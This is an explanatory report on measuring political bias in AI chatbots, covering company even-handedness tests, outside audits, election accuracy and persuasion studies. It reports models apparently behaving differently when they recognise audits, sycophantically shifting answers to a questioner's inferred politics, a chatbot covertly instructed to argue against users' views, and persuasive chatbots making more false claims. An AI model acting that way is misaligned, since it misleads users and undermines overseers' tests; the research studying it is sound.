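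The card also includes tests of the safety limits on election content. Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67 per cent of 300 prohibited election requests safely and refused none of 300 legitimate ones. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time. Those conversations were deliberately adversarial, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tests that use only single questions, such as Anthropic's test of even-handedness, can make a model look more reliable than it is.

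Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site.

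Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company's models had nearly maxed out older safety tests, OpenAI built harder ones from real conversations that its models had handled poorly. Anthropic could build a harder test from political conversations that its own models handled poorly.

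OpenAI told Axios in October 2025 that it would publish further bias results in the coming months. The Astra card's sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health and factual errors contain no political bias score. Anthropic's 2025 results compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 on a common test, but they don't cover later versions.

### Whether a bias score can block a release

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checks whether a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability.

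Neither company sets a minimum score in its description of its political bias test, and the September card for Mythos 5.1 reports even-handedness without one. Either company could have an internal minimum, but neither commits in these documents to holding back a model that scores badly.

The thresholds for harmful manipulation are the closest that Anthropic's card comes to a political threshold. Anthropic tests whether a model can plan and run covert influence operations, and a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of these thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets. The threshold concerns what someone could do with the model, so a chatbot could give slanted answers to every question without crossing it.

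Crossing a safety threshold commits the company to some response, unlike a bad bias score, but it doesn't automatically stop a release. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI does require a model to pass some alignment tests before its own staff can use it widely. The thresholds also leave room for judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's risk assessments are "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have triggered the next biology threshold, though he agrees with most of the decisions.

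There are good reasons to treat political bias differently from weapons risks. A company can correct a political slant after launch by changing the system prompt, but it can't take back weapon instructions that a model has already given out. Political bias also lacks an agreed definition, as Anthropic acknowledges. A fixed minimum score for neutrality could encourage developers to train for the test, which in the case of Anthropic's test might mean more false balance.

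The case for a minimum score is that it would commit a company before it knew the result. Without one, a company under commercial pressure can always decide that a poor score is good enough. A more modest rule might get most of the benefit, such as a promise to investigate and explain, before release, any large fall in score from one model to the next. That would not require agreement on what perfect neutrality is, and it would catch sudden changes of the kind a faulty round of training can cause.

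### Companies grading their own models

These tests can be criticized because the companies choose the questions, define bias and supply the grader. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade the same model's answers. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. The companies also have a reason to want good results, because a presidential order demands unbiased chatbots from companies that sell to the government (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*).

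Anthropic's main reply is that anyone can check its work. It published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so a critic can rerun the test with another grader or a different definition of even-handedness. The results also don't look like crude favouritism, since Claude as grader ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models. Eleven days after the post appeared, Anthropic corrected an error in it, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives from 28 to 35 per cent.

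OpenAI's test is harder to check. Outsiders could build a similar test from the sample questions and shortened grader's instructions in its post, but they couldn't repeat the same one. They can't verify the 0.01 per cent figure at all, because it comes from private conversations. However, that figure describes real use, which Anthropic's prompts only imitate.

Publishing the prompts also has a drawback: they can end up in training data, and a developer can train a model to do well on them without making it fairer elsewhere. New prompts would help detect this. The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is mildly reassuring, but even a perfect result on 36 pairs can't rule out a failure rate of about 8 per cent.

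Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to influence Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits. Those audits look for misaligned behaviour, so the figure does not directly measure how the model handles political questions. But a model that can recognise an audit may also recognise a standard request to argue one side of a famous controversy. Scoring real conversations, as OpenAI did, largely avoids this problem.

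Rerunning a test also can't show whether it covers what people ask. Most of the election conversations Anthropic studied were requests for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A test built around national controversies could miss a slant in those answers, where voters may have little other information.

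## Outside audits: slant and factual errors in released models

Journalists, academics, think tanks and nonprofits also test chatbots, and they choose their own questions and graders. Most find that chatbots lean left of centre, but they disagree about how far. A model that ranks last for neutrality in one audit can look balanced in another.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models contested policy questions designed by researchers. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, each model had to answer in 30 words with personalisation turned off, and a reporter then read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

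| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post must have used about 30 questions, because GPT-5.5's single purely right-leaning answer made up 3 per cent of its total. With that sample size, the finding that even Grok leaned left is weak. Grok gave roughly 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's split of 24 left-leaning answers to one right-leaning answer is unlikely to be chance.

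Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, but this is true of Grok only if its left-leaning and right-leaning answers are counted as offsetting each other. Grok's individual answers usually gave one side, and Claude gave both sides about twice as often as Grok did. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave many more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

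The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, and that both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. OpenAI's rules tell its models not to take a stance on moral questions, so GPT-5.5's death penalty answer appears to break them. Gemini usually presented two positions, even though thirty words left little room for both.

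Gemini's high score has a weakness too. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's scoring counts that as balance. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A model that treated every question as open would get a perfect score, even where this produced false balance.

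Anthropic told the Post that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Claude's result is compatible with this because Anthropic's test mostly checks whether Claude argues equally well for either side on request. A model could do that perfectly and still offer only left-leaning arguments to people who haven't asked for a side. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the Post, did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

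### Voting advice in Denmark

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* summarises two experiments that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society ran in February and March 2026. In one, models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires newspapers use to match voters with politicians. All the models came out at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats.

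In the other test, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. This comes closer to measuring harm, because a voter who shares a Conservative candidate's opinions should fairly often be told that the Conservatives are a good match. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

Those three parties are all on the right, but the chatbots too often recommended the free-market Liberal Alliance, as well as the centrist Moderates and the Red–Green Alliance on the far left. A general lean to the left can't explain the Liberal Alliance result. The models may favour parties with distinctive programmes, or know little about Danish politics, since most of their training text is in English. The researchers tested only what the models had learned in training, so a chatbot that searches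 the web could give different advice.

### Reports from right-leaning think tanks

In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials of Donald Trump's first administration, published *AI Transparency*, a brief on chatbots in which Burtell and Mahmood (2026) write that significant evidence shows systematic left-wing bias. Burtell told Fox News that "what we found was a general ideological bias" (*Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*). However, the brief contains no new test. Its main evidence is an earlier study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 political quizzes, and the exception had been deliberately trained to lean right.

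David Rozado, the New Zealand-based academic who wrote that study, also wrote the best-known British report, for the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank. *The Politics of AI* (Rozado, 2024) again found a left-leaning bias in 23 of 24 models, this time with questions suited to Britain and the European Union. *‘Woke’ chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study* (Attenborough, 2024) reports that Rozado's team had a GPT model score the sentiment of the answers. The chatbots were more negative about right-wing ideologies and politicians than about left-wing ones. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither study is good evidence about a model released in 2026.

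In a third report, for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado tested models using four methods. One compared the models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The others examined policy recommendations, the sentiment of text about public figures, and quiz results. Rozado found a left-leaning slant with all four methods, though its degree varied between models. This is stronger evidence than a single quiz because the four methods have different weaknesses.

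Rozado did most of the work behind the three think tanks' findings, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. But The Washington Post and the Danish researchers also found a lean to the left, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Rozado or on the politics of the sponsors.

### Errors of fact

Forum AI, a company that has experts judge chatbots' answers, published an accuracy audit in May 2026. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Experts judged over 12,000 responses, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

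At least 54 per cent of the election answers contained no factual error and failed only on bias or sources, which are matters of judgement. Nine in ten answers failed overall, so the standard may be too strict to separate good chatbots from bad ones. The 36 per cent figure also partly reflects how much chatbots write. If an answer makes ten factual statements and each has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the answer has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

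Accuracy is easier to check on questions about how to vote, since they usually have one correct answer. McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good of seven chatbots, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October 2026, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

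The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, got a similar result a month earlier. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English were faulty, though more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. About 12 per cent of all answers were inaccurate or outdated and could have seriously misled a voter. ISD chose states that had recently changed their election rules or faced lawsuits over them, so the national rate may be lower.

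States United's *AI and Elections* explains that these questions are hard for chatbots because registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. A chatbot can find an official page and still give the deadline for the wrong year.

In the test NPR reported, Claude got one answer in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have got about 7 per cent wrong on average. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, missing safeguards can't explain much of the gap between Claude and the other chatbots. Microsoft said it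 had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's general point is still fair, because a company can add protections to its own app that the underlying model lacks. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the organisation Democracy Works from the autumn. Auditors who tested the same model through the developer interface could miss that information and get worse results than ChatGPT users do.

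### Whether neutral chatbots are also accurate

The chatbots that look most neutral aren't always the most accurate. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test, yet ChatGPT made fewer errors than average on voting logistics. Claude presented both sides far more often than OpenAI's model but made more than three times as many voting logistics errors as ChatGPT. Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly balanced each other, but it conceded more to climate sceptics than any of the other five systems in Timoneda's experiment.

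These audits provide too little evidence to conclude that neutrality and accuracy conflict. Only a few chatbots appear in both kinds of audit, and the companies released new versions between June and October. The two results also depend on different parts of the product, so a developer could improve one without affecting the other. Training and standing instructions mostly determine whether a chatbot mentions the case for the death penalty. Giving the right registration deadline depends mostly on finding and reading the right web page.

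Forum AI used a better design for this question because its experts judged accuracy and bias in the same answers. But the 90 per cent figure combines the two, so readers can't tell from it whether the most biased answers were also the least accurate. Until auditors publish separate accuracy and bias scores for the same versions of each model, developers have no grounds for treating a good neutrality score as a sign of accuracy.

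### Why audits disagree about slant

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden found that GPT stood out for producing mostly neutral and balanced texts, whereas OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test. The two teams may have used different versions, but differences in method alone could explain much of the disagreement.

The Swedish researchers set 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. An analysis has room for several views and encourages a model to include them. A 30-word answer discourages this, and a multiple-choice quiz prevents it. A forced choice can reveal a lean that a longer answer would hide, but it can also make a model appear to have an opinion when it would normally lay out both sides.

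An audit's results also depend on which country's political scale it uses. The Chalmers team compared the texts with the positions of Swedish parties and found that most models were near the middle. Government-funded healthcare for everyone is a left-wing cause in the United States but ordinary policy in Sweden, so a sentence supporting it can be rated left-leaning by American standards and centrist by Swedish ones.

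Small changes in wording can also move a score. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) lists studies in which measured slant varied with the topic, the phrasing of the prompt, the framing of news and the local context. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and found that 36 express a right-wing view and 20 express a left-wing one. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would therefore score slightly to the right. Most models score well to the left, so the imbalance makes that finding more convincing.

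Törnberg and Schimmel's main finding concerns who appears to be asking the questions. They gave six models the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. For the survey questions, they measured how far each model's answers were from those of Democrats and of Republicans. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a policy, a model that supports it is 0.2 away from the Democrats and 0.7 away from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats.

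On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time. When the researchers began each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. It rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the added sentence described the person asking as a progressive Democrat instead.

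The models changed their answers much more for conservative questioners than for progressive ones. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. When the questioner's identity was not stated and the models were asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. When asked who was probably asking, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

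The effect may have other explanations. A model whose answers already match Democrats' on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left. The phrase "as a conservative Republican" may also act as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the effect. They argue that it doesn't account for all of it, partly because the models that leaned further left also tended to move further right (r = 0.80). This is weak evidence, because if all six models end up in roughly the same place, those that start further left must move further. The models' statements about what the questioner wants also may not reflect how they produced their answers.

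The study also doesn't show that the leftward lean is only a product of testing. When the questioner was a student doing civics homework, the answers hardly changed. They moved slightly to the right for an "ordinary American" and a retiree, by less than a tenth as much as for the conservative Republican. Most people don't announce their party before asking a question, so many users probably get answers close to those auditors get. Conservatives who do reveal their politics may get very different answers. Auditors could measure both by repeating each test with several kinds of questioner, as Törnberg and Schimmel recommend.

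### How one chatbot got five different results

Grok shows how these differences combine.

| Test | What Grok had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American readers, 2025 | Answer contested questions | Readers rated it among the most left-leaning models |
| Brookings, 2025 | Take two political quizzes | Moved right on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
| Timoneda, 2026 | Talk to users who revealed their politics | Moved towards the user's views only if the user was conservative |
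| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer in 30 words | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Chalmers University of Technology, 2026 | Write texts on Swedish election issues | Differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender |

Some of the variation comes from changes in the product. Brookings found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to shift noticeably as politics in Washington changed. A result from 2025 may be a poor guide to the version on sale a year later.

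A single score for a whole model can conceal slant on particular topics, because right-leaning answers on a few topics offset left-leaning ones on others. The Decoder notes that Grok leaned left on many of the Post's questions but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. Gender was also one of the issues on which Grok differed from the other models in the Swedish audit. The two audits used different tasks, countries and scoring methods, but Grok stood out on this topic in both, so it probably does treat the topic unusually.

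All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved much further for conservative questioners than for progressive ones. Grok was not among them, but the comparison makes Timoneda's result look less like a sign of conservative design.

### What an audit can show about causes

Grok's position on trans rights matches Elon Musk's public statements, and The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened deliberately. That is plausible, but Grok's answers alone can't establish it. The same position could come from a line in the system prompt, from the raters' instructions in post-training, or from posts on X that Grok draws on. Only the posts could produce it without anyone at xAI intending it.

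Burtell and Mahmood claim to have evidence that executives deliberately bias their models, but their example is thin because it rests on a reply that reads more like a joke than a product decision. In April 2025, after critics accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate tariffs, the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it".

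Outsiders can sometimes trace a slant to a cause outside the model. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's lower house election in February 2026, in which five models with web search recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other left-leaning parties were available. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran the experiment, attribute this to the websites the models could read. Major Japanese news outlets block AI systems, while the Communist Party's site is unusually open to them. The slant could therefore arise without anyone at the three companies favouring communism, and retraining the models to be more neutral might not have prevented it.

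Causes inside the company are much harder to find from outside. Burtell and Mahmood therefore want Congress to make the largest developers publish the values they train for, the changes they make in post-training and the results of their bias tests, without the government deciding what those values should be. This would help most with deliberate choices. If xAI had to publish what it trains Grok to say about trans rights, readers could tell whether the answers in the Post's test reflected company policy. The proposal would help less with accidents such as the one in Japan, which the companies may not have known about.

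## Studies with people: which answers both sides accept, and how far chatbots sway opinion

In studies with human participants, researchers have examined whether people who disagree about politics would accept a chatbot's answers, and whether those answers change anyone's mind. Audits score the answers but don't measure either of these.

### How slanted the answers seem to Americans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall released their first results in May 2025, a few months before the run in which readers rated Grok the most left-leaning model. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, producing 180,126 evaluations. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants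 said whether one answer was more biased, both were or neither was, and in which direction any bias leaned.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Participants saw four times as large a slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. OpenAI's o3 seemed to favour the Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on the other three, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed neutral on 21. Gemini was also the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test a year later.

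OpenAI replied that it designs ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and "not to push particular viewpoints". The researchers answered that they had measured what users see, whatever the company intends. Both statements can be true. The Alibaba answer that readers placed well to the left, for example, argued that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness and respects human life. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. A developer could add those points without changing any of the facts already in the answer.

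The researchers also instructed the models to answer neutrally. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Participants saw less slant in them, especially if they were Republicans, and judged them to be of higher quality. This is encouraging for developers because such an instruction is very easy to add. But some of the improvement could come just from sounding hesitant. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and acknowledged uncertainty, but ratings of slant alone can't distinguish an answer like that from a vague one.

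The questions were mostly about values, so the study doesn't show whether readers also mistake facts for bias. Hall told Harrison that on some questions, facts or principles may have to outweigh readers' perceptions.

### Maximum equal approval

An answer can have no slant and still be useless to everyone, as many refusals are. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed a more demanding standard. Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is approved by equal percentages of people on each side, and those percentages are as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called this maximum equal approval and compared it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

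Stray, Yang and colleagues made the idea precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and tested it in a large survey. For a prompt x and a possible response y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval of the two sides, each between 0 and 1. The definition then has two steps:

1. Discard every response that some other response beats, meaning that the other response scores at least as high with both sides and higher with one. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x).
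2. From the frontier, choose the response with the smallest gap between the two sides: arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x).

Suppose that a developer has three candidate answers to a question about gun control.

| Response | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

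The first step removes Response C because both sides prefer B, even though C has no gap. That leaves A, which does best with side 1, and B, which does best with side 2. The developer then chooses B because its gap is much smaller than A's. If the developer had looked only for the smallest gap, it would have chosen C, which both sides like less than B.

In theory, the frontier has exactly one best point, where both sides approve equally, if approval varies smoothly between possible responses and each side has some responses that it likes more than the other side does. But researchers can test only a few responses, so the way they measure the gap can matter. For example, one response might have approval of 0.90 from one side and 0.70 from the other, while a second has 0.65 and 0.72. A rule that minimises the gap would choose the second, although this lowers one side's approval by 0.25 and raises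 the other's by only 0.02. A rule that maximises the approval of the less satisfied side would choose the first. Stray and colleagues found that the two rules gave similar results in their data.

### What people approved of

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all from the discussion site Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged on either side. Each question received eight responses of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended without choosing between them.

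The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues, read one response on each issue and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". That makes 208,152 ratings, although they come from 29,736 readings and ratings on the seven statements correlated strongly. The researchers divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This was sensible because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

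| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

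Balanced responses scored about 0.06 lower with each side than responses written to agree with that side, a drop of less than 10 per cent, but 0.21 higher than responses written to agree with the other side. They achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other kind of response did so on more than three.

Every model's default answers leaned liberal except Grok's. Grok had the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but its position is much like that of response C. Both sides gave Claude's and Gemini's default answers higher average approval than Grok's, which were on the frontier for only one issue. Grok's average also combines opposite leans, since liberals liked its answers more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and transgender athletes.

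The approval lost by giving a balanced response also varied widely around the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for balanced responses than for responses that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues conclude that these people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin". Balanced answers are therefore least welcome on some of the issues where complaints of bias are most likely.

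These results complicate another finding by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even those slanted towards their own party. However, participants in that study judged both slant and quality, and some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it. Stray and colleagues assigned responses at random and recorded people's positions separately, so their finding that people most approve of answers they agree with is more reliable. People do seem to recognise fairness, though. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", balanced responses lost 2 per cent or less.

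Responses to charged questions received significantly lower approval than responses to neutral ones (p < 0.01). OpenAI's models also did worse on charged questions in the company's own test. Participants in the Berkeley survey read questions that other people had written, so hostile wording in the question may have lowered their opinion of the answer. Someone who typed the same angry question might react differently.

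### Why approval can't replace accuracy

All the participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. The sample was mostly female and fairly young, and the balanced responses all came from one model following a strict template. The method should work in other countries, since researchers only need to identify the sides, but the scores might differ.

A more serious limit is that the survey covered only questions of value, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. On factual questions, maximum equal approval could reward false balance. Suppose an accurate answer about the cause of global warming gets approval of 0.85 from people who accept the science and 0.40 from sceptics, while a vague answer gets 0.60 from both. Each side prefers a different answer, so both answers are on the frontier, and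 the rule selects the vague one.

Stray and colleagues expect the rule to encourage factual answers in practice, because people would object to misleading arguments from the other side. They leave this for future research.

### How far chatbots change opinions

Stray rejects defining a neutral chatbot as one that leaves people's opinions unchanged, because a model trained to meet that definition would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. A shift in opinion is therefore not proof of bias. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, only to discuss politics and include their own thoughts. The shift would be a fault if the models left out important facts, but not if they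 had better arguments.

Models can be very effective when used to persuade. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in three countries, including the United States and Poland. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that brief conversations moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect was strongest when the chatbot supported a candidate the person had initially opposed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models on two issues and found that the models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

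In experiments like these, researchers set up a political conversation and tell the chatbot to win the argument. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study even knew it would try to persuade them. Ordinary users may never have such a conversation, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

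The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing a related topic such as jobs or taxes. The other participants used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

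Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 95 per cent interval for the smaller figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on support could be zero. On the more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, the effect of covert argument was only just statistically significant.

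The covert chatbot had less effect partly because the subject seldom came up. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

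The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted. As a rough guide, in an earlier test on the same platform, people paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it became more favourable towards it by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert argument's effect.

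Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried the covert approach might lose customers.

These results make it less likely that a chatbot could quietly change many people's politics while helping with other things. They are less reassuring about slanted answers to political questions, because a user who asks about politics gives the chatbot an opening to discuss it, which the covert chatbot usually lacked. Such conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. They expect people who raise politics to be harder to persuade than average. They also warn that a determined company could sway users more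 than their restrained instruction did, for example by training the model to be persuasive, and that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### Whether persuasive chatbots are less accurate

In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran experiments, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents, according to Nature Asia, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know". Another possibility is that these candidates' campaigns had made more false claims for the models to repeat, in which case the pattern might not hold for other right-wing candidates.

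*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also reports experiments in which more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive increased their effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Newer models weren't always more accurate. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier.

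Readers can't be relied on to notice false claims. Science News reports that chatbots were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false, and in Lin and colleagues' study, opinions shifted most among people who had initially opposed the candidate the chatbot argued for. This counts against the hope that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. However, those participants heard only one side, and a balanced answer would have put a rebuttal next to the false claim.

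A test of even-handedness that doesn't score accuracy would not detect the uneven errors in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A model could pass by writing equally long, fluent and convincing cases for two candidates, even if one case contained many more false statements.

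## Training experiments: what reducing slant does to accuracy and refusals

Researchers can test whether making a model more neutral makes it less accurate or less safe by training or altering a model and measuring what else changes. Audits and surveys can't show whether this happens, because they describe chatbots that companies have already released. The experiments mostly use small open models, because the leading companies don't let outsiders retrain theirs.

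### Training for truth

The best-known experiment of this kind tested how training for truth affects slant, rather than how reducing slant affects accuracy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and four collections of facts, giving 12 combinations. The collections consisted of science facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that lead models into common errors, and very obvious facts and falsehoods written by other language models.

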